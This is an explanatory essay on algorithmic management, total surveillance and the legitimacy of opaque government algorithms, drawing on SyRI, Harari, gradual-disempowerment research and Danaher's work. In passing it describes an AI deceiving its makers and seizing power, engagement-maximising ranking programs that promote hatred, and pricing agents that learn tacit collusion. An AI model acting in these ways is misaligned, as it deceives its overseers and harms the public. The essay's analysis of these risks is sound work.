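# Total surveillance, algorithmic management and the public's loss of understanding: the arguments and the evidence

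## How algorithms watch, sort and manage people

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning inputs into a result. Tax offices use algorithms to pick returns for audit, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, delivery firms to assign jobs, and social networks to decide which posts a user sees first. Much of this is routine work that clerks once did with card files. It became a political subject because an organisation that collects records about people, combines them and acts on the result gains informational power, which comes from knowing more about others than they know about you, or from controlling what they see.

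Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline people, at work first and by extension elsewhere. It requires some monitoring, but not of everybody. Total surveillance is the extreme form of monitoring. It covers nearly everyone nearly all the time, and a person or program analyses what it records. A million hours of stored film would not qualify if nobody had looked at it.

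### One decision, step by step

The Dutch state built a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to find welfare fraud, and a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it in 2020. SyRI used records that public bodies already held for their own purposes. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the Information Bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept the key to the codes in a separate file. It then ran an algorithm that compared the coded records with a list of risk indicators. The legislator gave the example of two people who live together but report different addresses. They are probably claiming too much, because a couple living apart can draw more in benefits.

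The mismatch in such a couple's records shows only when somebody links one set of records to another, which is why so much of the argument about surveillance concerns linking. Linking raises a population's legibility, meaning how far those who govern can see, count and act on its members. The Bureau sent the cases with "increased risk" to the Ministry, whose staff investigated them. The system therefore had human oversight, which means that a person reviews, or can overrule, what an algorithm recommends or does.

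SyRI's working risk models stayed secret, so the scoring step is easier to follow in another Dutch system, which the student-grant agency used until 2023 to look for improper claims. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, and that an organisation uses to sort people for treatment. The formula appears in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025):

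risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depended on the type of education and was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher levels and 1.0 for a university of applied sciences. R₂ combined the student's age with the distance to the parents' home, and R₃ depended on current age. A score from 60 to 79 meant "high risk", and one from 80 to 180 put the student in the top category.

Suppose that two students have the same age and distance, and that R₂ and R₃ add up to 70 for both. The student at the university of applied sciences scores 70, while the one in lower vocational training scores 84 and enters the top band, solely because of the kind of school they attend. The score is a points total, so 84 does not mean an 84% chance of cheating, and someone had to choose 80 as the start of the top band.

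The outcome of each action then goes back into the records. People are recorded as fraudsters only if someone investigates them, so the records partly reflect where investigators chose to look. Help also distorts the records. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) uses data from a child-welfare office that screens in about half of the referrals it receives, for investigation and possible services. Another referral follows within six months in 25% of all cases. The estimated rate would be 30% if the office screened in no one and 20% if it screened in everyone. An official deciding whether a family needs attention wants to know the risk if nobody steps in, which averages 30%. A model fitted naively to the raw outcomes instead predicts the 25% average, which mixes the family's own risk with the effect of past help. Families whom the office helped successfully will look safe in the records,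 so the model may recommend against helping similar families.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The student-grant formula is a hand-written rule. People chose its factors and numbers, and anyone who has the formula can redo the sum on paper. With a trained model, programmers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a program, not a person, sets the model's internal weights by adjusting them until its predictions fit those cases. A model may have millions of these weights.

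A language model is also a trained model, fitted to enormous quantities of text, and it produces text. It can summarise a claimant's file, draft the refusal letter or recommend a decision. It can also write the code for a separate risk model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* examines this last use. The paper assesses the code and explanations that language models generated for problems like the child-welfare one, without running the resulting models on data. A language model can thus determine whether the 30% target or the 25% target is used, and an official who receives working code with a fluent explanation may not notice that there was a choice.

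"AI" refers to the last two kinds, and people often use it loosely for the first. The student-grant formula sorted people by their schooling without machine learning.

### Why a good test can flag mostly innocent people

The share of flags that are wrong depends on both the quality of the test and the rarity of what it looks for. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people with a test that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

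| | If 10,000 are offenders | If 100 are offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Others flagged | 49,500 | 49,995 |
| Total flagged | 58,500 | 50,085 |
| Offenders among the flagged | 15% | 0.2% |

The test is the same in both columns. In general, if *p* is the share of offenders in the population, *s* the share of offenders whom the test catches and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then the share of offenders among the flagged is

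*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the term for the innocent swamps the term for the guilty.

For half of the flagged people in the right-hand column to be offenders, the share of innocent people flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Applying a second, equally accurate test to the flagged people would shorten the list to about 2,600 names, of whom 3% would be offenders. These figures hold only if the two tests make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both use the same records.

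The test is still of some use. A flagged person in the right-hand column is about 18 times as likely to be an offender as someone picked at random, which might justify a second look at a file. It would be a poor reason to stop someone's benefits, because only 0.2% of the people flagged are offenders. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the agency does to the other 99.8%.

### Opacity, and what would count as a cure

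A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot tell how or why it reached its result. (The philosopher John Danaher uses "opacity" more narrowly, for reasoning that humans cannot comprehend.) In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when the operator withholds the workings, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since publishing code does little for people who cannot read it. The third is the complexity of machine learning. A trained model may combine so many variables in so many ways that even its own engineers cannot explain how it reached a result.

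In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) discusses two sources of opacity, complexity and proprietary secrecy, and treats them as different in law but similar in effect, because either way the public cannot see acceptable reasons behind a decision. That seems right about how a refusal feels to the person refused, but the source matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. A court can order an agency to publish a secret formula, and an adviser can explain a technical one, but neither remedy does much for a model that its makers cannot follow.

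Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, whether or not it helps anyone understand the system. An explanation tells the recipient why the system decided as it did, in terms they can follow and use. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge the decision before someone who can change it. For example, an insurer raises a driver's premium. It has put its 90-page rating manual online, so she has transparency, but she cannot work out from the manual which of her habits raised the premium. If the insurer writes to her that she often drives after midnight, she has an explanation. She may reply that she works nights at a hospital, but she cannot contest the decision if the person on the telephone can only read out the reason and cannot change the price.

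Abiri suggests that operators who cannot explain individual decisions could instead publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters of reasons when much is at stake, and offer a predictable review process. Abiri bases part of the case on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when authorities give reasons they can follow. An institution could exploit this finding to get people to accept bad decisions, but the review guards against that if the reviewer can change the result.

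### The worry before AI

In 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, proposed a national data centre to make federal data easier for researchers to use. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed. Edgar Dunn, hired by the government to review the plan, thought that storing the data in one place would not be enough, because researchers needed records that they could match with one another.

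The same feature alarmed members of Congress. At hearings in 1966, the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House inquiry, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he feared what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years. The writer Vance Packard suspected that an American Big Brother would turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". The press was hostile, a House subcommittee urged delay in 1968, and the government never built the centre. Kraus traces the Privacy Act of 1974 back to this dispute.

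It is less clear how much the opponents prevented. A Senate survey launched in 1966 found that the federal government already held more than three billion records on individuals, and Kraus observes that technology has since made it easier to share and link records without such a centre. According to History News Network, the historian Sarah Igo sees the proposal as a focus for existing unease about computerised records.

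France had its own scandal in 1974, when the press revealed SAFARI, a project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public files. Philippe Boucher's article in *Le Monde* was titled "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"), according to Vie publique, a French government information site. The government temporarily barred new links between files unless the prime minister approved them, and appointed a commission whose work led to the data protection law of January 1978. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970, and a Swedish one took effect in 1973.

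The French law regulated decisions as well as files. Article 2 in the final text of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public authorities and private bodies from basing one on such a profile alone. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Modern European law contains provisions descended from both articles.

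The law also created a regulator, the CNIL, which had some influence. In June 1980 it reviewed a plan for computerised identity cards. It objected to a machine-readable zone and insisted that each number should identify the card, not its holder, so that nobody would have one number for life. The government gave way on both points, according to the CNIL's own *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980).

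West Germany planned a census for the spring of 1983 that would have asked about religion, sources of income, rent and the journey to work. Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* describes citizens' initiatives that called on households to boycott it. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) let nearly all the questions stand, subject to further safeguards, but struck down the rules that let officials compare census answers with the civil registers and pass individual data, even without names, to other authorities.

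The court's reasoning has outlasted the dispute over the census. The court held that once computers can link files, no item of personal data is insignificant, because its importance depends on what it may be combined with. From the constitution it derived a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their own data. A legal order would violate that right if citizens could no longer tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them". The court reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at an assembly might stay at home, and that democracy needs them to take part. When people give up lawful acts because they think someone may be watching, this is called a chilling effect. The court inferred the effect from how people could be expected to behave, so researchers have to measure whether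 it occurs and how strongly.

The judges allowed the state to limit the right for an overriding public interest, by a clear and proportionate law, and they defended official statistics as indispensable to social policy. They also remarked, in this case about a census, that only experts could fully grasp what modern data processing made possible. Burrell described the same lack of expertise 33 years later.

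### Four positions

Some present-day writers think the court's fear understates the problem. They expect networks of algorithms to watch, sort and decide so much that neither citizens nor officials can understand what governs them. The political side of this is usually called algocracy, meaning government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in and understand public decisions. Other writers think that calling the networks inscrutable excuses their owners. In their view, particular people buy the systems, set the thresholds and profit from them, and the danger is that those people are few.

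A smaller group argues the opposite. If technology one day lets a handful of people kill millions, they say, we may need close surveillance of everybody to survive. The right-hand column of the table is a problem for this view, since would-be mass murderers are very rare and a search for them would raise many false alarms. Its defenders can answer that preventing one catastrophe would justify a great many of those. The remaining camp thinks all of this is overstated, and that the systems work less well, and meet more resistance, than their sellers or critics suppose.

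These camps disagree about facts as well as values. They dispute whether anyone can watch nearly everyone and make sense of the data, and how much of work, pay and public benefits algorithms already manage. They also dispute whether the people affected can understand the results and get wrong ones reversed, who is gaining informational power, and whether that power affects politics. The possibility of lock-in, an arrangement so hard to reverse that it may last indefinitely, underlies these questions. In France and Germany in the 1970s and 1980s, public outcry could still stop a file or a census, and the camps disagree about how long that will remain true.

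## The view that people will be ruled by networks nobody understands

The best-known version of this view comes from Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian whose popular books have sold more than 50 million copies. In *Homo Deus* (2015) he imagined people dissolving in the flow of data like a clump of earth in a river. He returns to the theme in *Nexus* (2024), which, as Australian Book Review notes, retells history as a story about information networks. Harari fears that AI will worsen human conflicts and divide the world behind a "Silicon Curtain". In the prologue he dismisses the Hollywood picture of robots shooting people in the streets as unlikely and a distraction. He also fears that Chinese, Russians and Americans alike will be ruled by algorithms that none of them can understand. His case for this last outcome has four steps.

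### Harari's four steps

Harari thinks of a state, a church or an army as a network of people joined by information, and his argument begins with the claim that computers have become members of such networks. Older technologies carried the information, but people made the choices. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine *Noema*, he says that someone had to decide what a printing press would print and which city an atom bomb would hit. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place.

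Harari's argument needs only the claim that programs produce outcomes nobody chose, either for the case at hand or in advance by writing a rule. It doesn't depend on whether a program really "decides" anything, which philosophers can dispute. The Dutch student-grant formula doesn't fit the claim, because people picked every number in it. Harari's main example, which does fit, is the ranking of posts on social media. Companies set their programs the goal of keeping users on the site for longer, and the programs ended up promoting hatred and fear because these did it best. The website Founding Fuel, summarising *Nexus*, gives the case of Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms kept promoting harmful material about the Rohingya. The example is weaker than Harari makes it, though, because people at Facebook chose the goal and could have changed it.

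A program can have this kind of power without broad intelligence. Harari compares it to a brilliant tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but can move enormous sums by working within the legal system. He expects "AI bureaucrats", not armed robots, to give the orders.

He next argues that software can watch people continuously. Human informers sleep and draw wages, so even a police state that relied on them could follow only some people some of the time. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) offers the occupied West Bank as a prototype. By his account, Israeli cameras, drones and spy software monitor calls, posts and journeys, and algorithms pick out suspects, which allows surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million Palestinians.

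The third step is that programs increasingly act on what other programs produce. Harari recounts that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they found the mistake. People still had to act on the translation, and they were able to correct the error, but such intermediaries may become rarer. Harari describes self-driving cars that cross a junction as parts of one algorithm, and billions of AI doctors that all receive information about a new disease within a split second. He presents both as advantages, but a false finding would reach the doctors just as quickly.

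The last step of the argument concerns democracy, which Harari describes as a network in which many people and bodies make decisions, and in which elections, courts and a free press can correct the centre's mistakes. Those mechanisms work only if somebody can recognise a mistake and explain it to others. An official who cannot assess a recommendation has little reason to overrule it, and journalists cannot write a story about it if they cannot work out how it was reached.

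Nobody has to force people to accept rule by networks they don't understand. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari calls the robot uprising "a very comforting myth", because it implies that people will always make the best decisions. He worries more about advice that is usually good. Drivers who follow Google Maps for years stop knowing their way around their own city. They can still ignore the directions, but they no longer know enough to do so sensibly. Officials who rely on a risk model could similarly lose the knowledge they need to judge its advice, and human oversight would then be only a formality.

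### The dictator's difficulty

Harari has changed his view, or at least his emphasis, on whether AI will obey its owners. In 2018 he wrote that we should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters", and so let the powerful consolidate their power. By 2024 he was insisting that AI is an agent rather than a tool, which leads to rule by nobody instead of rule by a few owners. The two claims can be partly reconciled, because a program that maximises engagement can follow its instructions exactly and still do something its owner never intended.

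The change matters most for his account of dictatorship. In 2018 he argued that the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States partly because no group of officials in one place could process all the information they collected. Machine learning might remove that disadvantage. A government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million.

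In the 2024 interview, Harari presents this as one hypothesis among several and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, a central AI will still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has nobody who can correct them. Second, the dictator acquires a subordinate he cannot check. Harari observes that generals, governors and relatives overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. A ruler who sees the country only through one system's reports is similarly dependent on that system, and whoever or whatever shapes the reports has power over him.

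Harari's own view that most information is not truth raises a further doubt. If factory managers send in false figures to keep their jobs, a faster computer will still be processing false figures. The Soviet comparison cannot settle how much real autocracies gain from these systems, which is a question for evidence.

### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They put more weight on a less noticed reason, that institutions need people in order to function. Wages make up around 60% of American national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so the economy consists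 largely of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order.

If AI does this work more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do it. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that a state's dependence on its citizens helped to create may survive after that dependence ends.

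The obvious hope is that one institution will rescue another. Kulveit and colleagues think that each rescue can move the problem elsewhere:

| | What ties it to people now | What could loosen the tie | How a rescue could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages buy the products | Machine labour replaces wages | The state pays everyone an income, and everyone then depends on the state |
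| State | Governments need taxes, soldiers and willing officials | Taxes on AI profits, automated policing and administration | Citizens get more say, but AI-made culture shapes what they ask for |
| Culture | Ideas need living people to hold and spread them | Programs write, select and spread ideas | The state regulates culture, and so controls what citizens hear |

The institutions can also make one another worse. A firm that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of that profit on lobbying against rules that would slow the replacement, and on advertising that makes the change seem natural. Looser rules bring more profit, which pays for more lobbying. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both politicians and public attitudes, so the only new part of this loop is the number of people firms could eventually do without.

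Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, whereas in a machine revolt an AI deceives its makers and seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that getting each AI to follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. There would also be no single moment when people discovered that they had lost control. They might even grow richer while their influence shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food in an economy that had stopped being geared to their needs.

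*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise for some time and then collapse shortly before full automation. If that is right, good wages today are weak evidence against the theory, and the theory is hard to refute early on, which ought to bother its supporters. They suggest measures such as AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of the path, from capable AI through its wide adoption to people who have lost their jobs and cannot pay for basic needs. In this version, no single faulty system causes the harm, so most of the protection would have to come after AI is developed, from managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are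 met.

This argument depends surprisingly little on whether people can understand how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues expect laws and official decisions to become harder to follow, but a government that published all its code could still ignore citizens it did not need. Harari made a related point in 2018, when he wrote that it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation. Exploited workers can gain leverage by striking because their employers want their work.

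### When programs react to one another

Harari's third step has since become a research subject. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce by studying its parts separately. The paper works through two scenarios, an electricity grid run by AI agents and a welfare system.

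One pattern in the grid scenario is herding. Suppose a million households use software that waits for the electricity price to drop before charging their cars. When it drops, all the cars start charging at once, and the jump in demand creates a problem for the grid that no single program caused. Another pattern is tacit collusion. Programs that set prices may each learn that undercutting a rival only provokes the rival to cut its price too, so prices stay high without any secret agreement for a competition authority to find.

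Darius and colleagues describe "implicit social scoring" in welfare. A benefits program might mark a claimant as unreliable after a missed appointment, a housing program might then use that mark to move her down its list, and a job-placement program might count her poor housing against her. Together, these decisions would give her something close to a citizen score, though nobody designed one. Even if she successfully contested the missed appointment, the later decisions might stand, because no office is responsible for the sequence.

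These scenarios are constructed, and Darius and colleagues describe research on the subject as only beginning. The scenarios show how such harm could arise and why testing each program separately might miss it, but not how often it happens.

### Markets and bureaucracies are already beyond anyone's grasp

Losing understanding of a system does not entail losing control of it, so Harari's fourth step does not follow from the other three without further argument. Kulveit and colleagues themselves use the example of a city's coffee supply, which farmers, agronomists, hauliers and baristas keep up mostly out of self-interest. Nobody directs the supply or understands how it works, but a customer can still stop buying. Similarly, few voters could explain how their tax authority works, but an electorate can still vote out a government.

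People can control a system they don't understand only if they can tell when its results are bad and somebody cares whether they leave. They can tell that coffee is bad by tasting it. But a creditworthy borrower cannot tell from a refusal whether the bank made a mistake, and a defendant cannot check a secret risk score by looking at his sentence, which was the complaint in the Loomis case in Wisconsin. In cases like these, people need an explanation to judge the result.

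No one in a ministry knows everything it does, but some official usually knows why she rejected a particular file, and a judge can ask her. Similarly, many people in the coffee trade understand their own part of it. If complex trained models make the intermediate decisions, there may be no one who knows why any given decision was made. Kulveit and colleagues add that reviewing those decisions might require more AI.

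Speed makes this worse when the harm comes before anyone can object. An automated benefits office could stop 10,000 payments overnight, while a tribunal hears appeals one at a time. Scale is a different problem. Copies of a program share its mistakes, so competition may not protect people when competitors use the same one. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly refuse one sound applicant in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they buy the same score and use the same cut-off, all three wrongly refuse one in 20.

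Speed and scale are differences of degree, and people have some experience of handling both. Independence from human cooperation is more serious. Markets need customers, and bureaucracies need clerks, who might leak a document, delay work or quietly make an exception. An automated office can do without those clerks. The two arguments support each other here, because Kulveit and colleagues explain why an institution might stop responding when people object, and Harari explains why people might not know what to object to.

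Harari rejects the suggestion that companies could simply switch AI off. He says that they could shut down one malfunctioning system, but that nobody could have switched off the Industrial Revolution, and nobody could switch off every army, hospital and school that comes to run on AI. This is persuasive, but it has little to do with whether people understand the systems. Engineers understand the electricity grid quite well, and no country could switch that off either. Harari is describing lock-in through dependence, which would arise even if people understood every algorithm perfectly.

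### What the critics say is missing

*Nexus* warns people never to summon powers they cannot control, a moral it takes from Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* replies that humanity has often set powerful forces in motion with effects it never intended. Some of the results were disastrous, but people did not need complete control beforehand to gain some later.

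Harari also states some of his claims more confidently than the evidence supports. He says that primitive social media algorithms have already endangered American democracy, but researchers still dispute how much those algorithms affect politics. He is more careful about the future, saying that the outcome is not predetermined, that networks can take different forms, and that no technical obstacle prevents citizens from turning surveillance on governments and companies. He also grants that pooling data has done enormous good. About half of German children born in Goethe's day reached the age of 15, compared with 95.6% of children worldwide by 2020, and he credits shared medical records with part of the improvement.

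In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse, where society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone fights back. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend. He expects serious conflict over AI well before any final loss of control, perhaps set off merely by the expectation of that loss.

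Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily", because the pressures on each institution spill over into the others. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but Jedlička is right that it does not justify leaving resistance out. However, he does not show that resistance would succeed. He calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic, and his list of social mechanisms includes lock-in.

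The West German census of 1983 offers evidence for both sides. Its opponents won their case against linking the records without having to understand the computers. But the census needed millions of households to fill in forms, which gave a boycott some force. The Dutch SyRI system used existing records, so no claimant could have stopped it by refusing to take part. Stopping it required a court ruling and a government willing to obey it.

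## Whether government by opaque algorithms can be legitimate

Most complaints about systems like SyRI concern their mistakes. But many people would also object to a benefits program that made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, if neither claimants nor officials could follow its reasoning. It isn't obvious that the objection would be justified. A claimant who gets the correct payment has lost no money, so if she has been wronged, the wrong must lie in how the decision was made or in who had the right to make it.

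The dispute here is about legitimacy in the philosophers' sense, which is a government's right to make decisions and enforce them on people who may disagree. Abiri uses the word as sociologists do, for a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise it rightfully. A government can have either one without the other, since people may accept a clever fraud or reject a fair ruler.

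### Danaher's argument

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. The first is hiddenness, where organisations collect and use personal data covertly and without consent. Courts have experience with this complaint, which is about privacy. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years. The second complaint is opacity, which Danaher uses in the narrower sense of reasoning that humans cannot follow. A taxpayer could consent to every use of her data and receive a copy of all of it, and still not know why the tax office chose to audit her.

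Danaher thinks the legitimacy of a procedure depends on both its results and how it treats people, so catching tax evaders is not enough to make the audits legitimate. Some philosophers think only results matter, but Danaher objects that this would let officials treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the view that only the procedure matters, because a process can treat everyone with respect and still end in a terrible decision. Because he weighs both, a gain in accuracy can in principle make up for some loss of understanding.

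For the procedural side he borrows from David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy who asked why the people who know most should not simply rule. As Danaher gives it, the case for their rule goes like this:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. In any society, some people can judge better than others which outcomes those are.
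3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund presents this as a threat to anyone who cares only about outcomes, and he rejects the conclusion. He holds that a legitimate procedure must also be justifiable to the people subject to it, with reasons they can understand. Experts can be right and still fail this test, because they may know more than they can put into words, or may be able to explain what they know to other experts but not to the public.

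Danaher then puts software in the experts' place. The rulers in Estlund's argument do not have to be a permanent class of clever people. It is enough that a government prefers one way of deciding because it gives better answers, and governments can prefer software for that reason. Danaher's own argument is short:

- Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
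- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
- Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates it with the "chaotic storage" that Amazon introduced in some large warehouses. A traditional storekeeper keeps books together and sorts them alphabetically, so anyone who knows the scheme can find a title. In Amazon's system, every arriving item gets a barcode and goes wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may end up next to a frying pan. When an order comes in, software plots the worker's route from shelf to shelf. The system apparently wastes less and turns stock over faster, and everybody understands what it is for. But nobody could remember all the barcodes and free shelves, so the workers cannot find their way around without the software.

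The warehouse shows how people come to depend on a program they had good reason to welcome, but calling this a loss of legitimacy would be a stretch. A worker whom the software sends to the wrong shelf can see that the item isn't there, and Amazon does not claim to govern anyone through its shelving software. Danaher expects the same pattern on a larger scale in public decisions, where the person affected usually has no such simple way to check for a mistake.

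He is rather vague about how much people need to understand. He says taxpayers must know more than that a program picks out likely evaders, and must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, but they don't need every technical detail. He doubts that agencies will build many systems that allow even this, because of secrecy laws, machine learning and layering. Programmers build each new program on top of older ones by other teams, and the useful result comes from all of them together.

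One could object that the real rulers are then the programmers and the managers who instruct them. Danaher answers that the systems can become too complex for even their makers to understand. If the makers do understand them, he says, the public has only replaced rule by software with the rule by experts that Estlund describes.

### The cost of refusing the software

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged citizens to sabotage such systems. Danaher thinks this would be difficult, because the devices that supply the data are everywhere and people need them for daily life. He also thinks it might be wrong, because the systems can help fund public services. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software can help reduce evasion by comparing financial records that no official has time to connect.

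The software may also be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation protects minorities by limiting the discretion that lets officials act on unconscious biases. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from privileged people, who can count on human officials, but not programs, to be biased in their favour. Danaher is more cautious because programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. Anyone who wants to remove the software therefore has to show that the people it sorts would be better off without it.

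### Four ways of living with it

Danaher next looks for ways to use the software without losing the public's part in government. The most familiar is human review. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Its successor, the GDPR, keeps that right with exceptions, and when an exception applies, people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part certain high-risk systems played in a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

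Danaher has two doubts about review. First, a reviewer can't check the reasoning of a model that she can't follow. Second, if the law allowed only models that experts can follow, citizens and judges would have to take the experts' word for what the models did, so the experts would still rule. The second doubt seems hasty, because an expert witness who tells a court how a program works does not decide the case, and the other side can call its own expert. Danaher grants that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to overcome, and he fears that large datasets will widen the gap between those who control them and everyone else.

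Another possibility is to enhance people's abilities. In 2013 Danaher suggested that drugs or brain implants might help people take part in public decisions, but by 2016 he no longer thought this would be enough. Modest enhancement could bring more people up to the level of the most capable, but even they can't understand a system that works on billions of data points. The technology was also mostly speculative, and the rich might get it first.

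Advocates of "sousveillance", or watching from below, want citizens to turn cameras and sensors on the authorities. Danaher quickly dismisses this idea because recording devices collect data that someone still has to make sense of. A claimant could film an official reading a risk score off a screen without learning anything about where the score came from.

That leaves partnership, in which citizens use their own software to interpret the government's. In 2016 this was largely a forecast, but today anyone can give an official letter to a chatbot and ask what it means. Danaher's objections still largely hold. Institutions with large datasets gain more from such tools than individuals do. Individuals also depend on whoever builds their assistant, and they may just obey it. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, being a top player could be a disadvantage, because top players overruled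 the machine too often.

Some philosophers hold that the tools people think with are literally part of their minds, so an assistant's understanding might count as its user's own. Danaher replies that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that someone who gets an answer from a calculator has not consciously followed the calculation. He also considers merging brains with computers, but finds this fanciful and notes that it might dissolve the separate individual whose participation it was meant to protect.

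His best hope is that the law will permit only reviewable systems and that enhancement will let ordinary people do some of the reviewing. He isn't confident that this will happen in time. Much of his pessimism comes from his assumption that citizens must understand the systems themselves.

### What the powerful owe, and to whom

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks less of each citizen and more of those in power. If one person can shape another's prospects but not the reverse, the two are not equals, however kindly the first behaves. Good decisions can therefore justify what someone uses power for, but not how he uses it or whether he has the right to. Lazar thinks that citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator. On his view, an opaque system could wrong even a claimant who gets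 the correct payment.

Lazar infers that the governed must be able to find out whether those in power follow the rules and have the authority they claim. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. The town did choose him, but nobody, including him, can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give the constables authority.

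On this view, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. The explanations available must allow a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether the system is legitimate, but the powerful don't have to explain every decision to everyone. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who is responsible for it. They don't need a technical account of the model's inner workings, so an agency could answer most of these questions even about a model whose calculations its own engineers can't follow.

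A harder item on Lazar's list is that people should be able to check that a system decides for the right reasons and does not, for instance, mistake a correlation for a cause. Where possible, this calls for models whose factors people can tell apart. Lazar compares a community that relies on inscrutable models to someone who runs her life by horoscope and happens to do well. She may have no complaint about the results, but she has less say in her own life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why.

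Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues instead from the individual's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means roughly being able to look after your own interests because you understand the decisions that affect you. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot choose to leave. For example, a woman on benefits who is considering weekend work needs to know beforehand how it would affect her payments, so that she can plan. If the payments stop, she needs to know why, so that she can object. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations of how the rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules, and that the burden of providing these explanations is tolerable. A published account of the whole system might satisfy Lazar's competent citizen without telling this claimant what she needs to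 know about her own payments.

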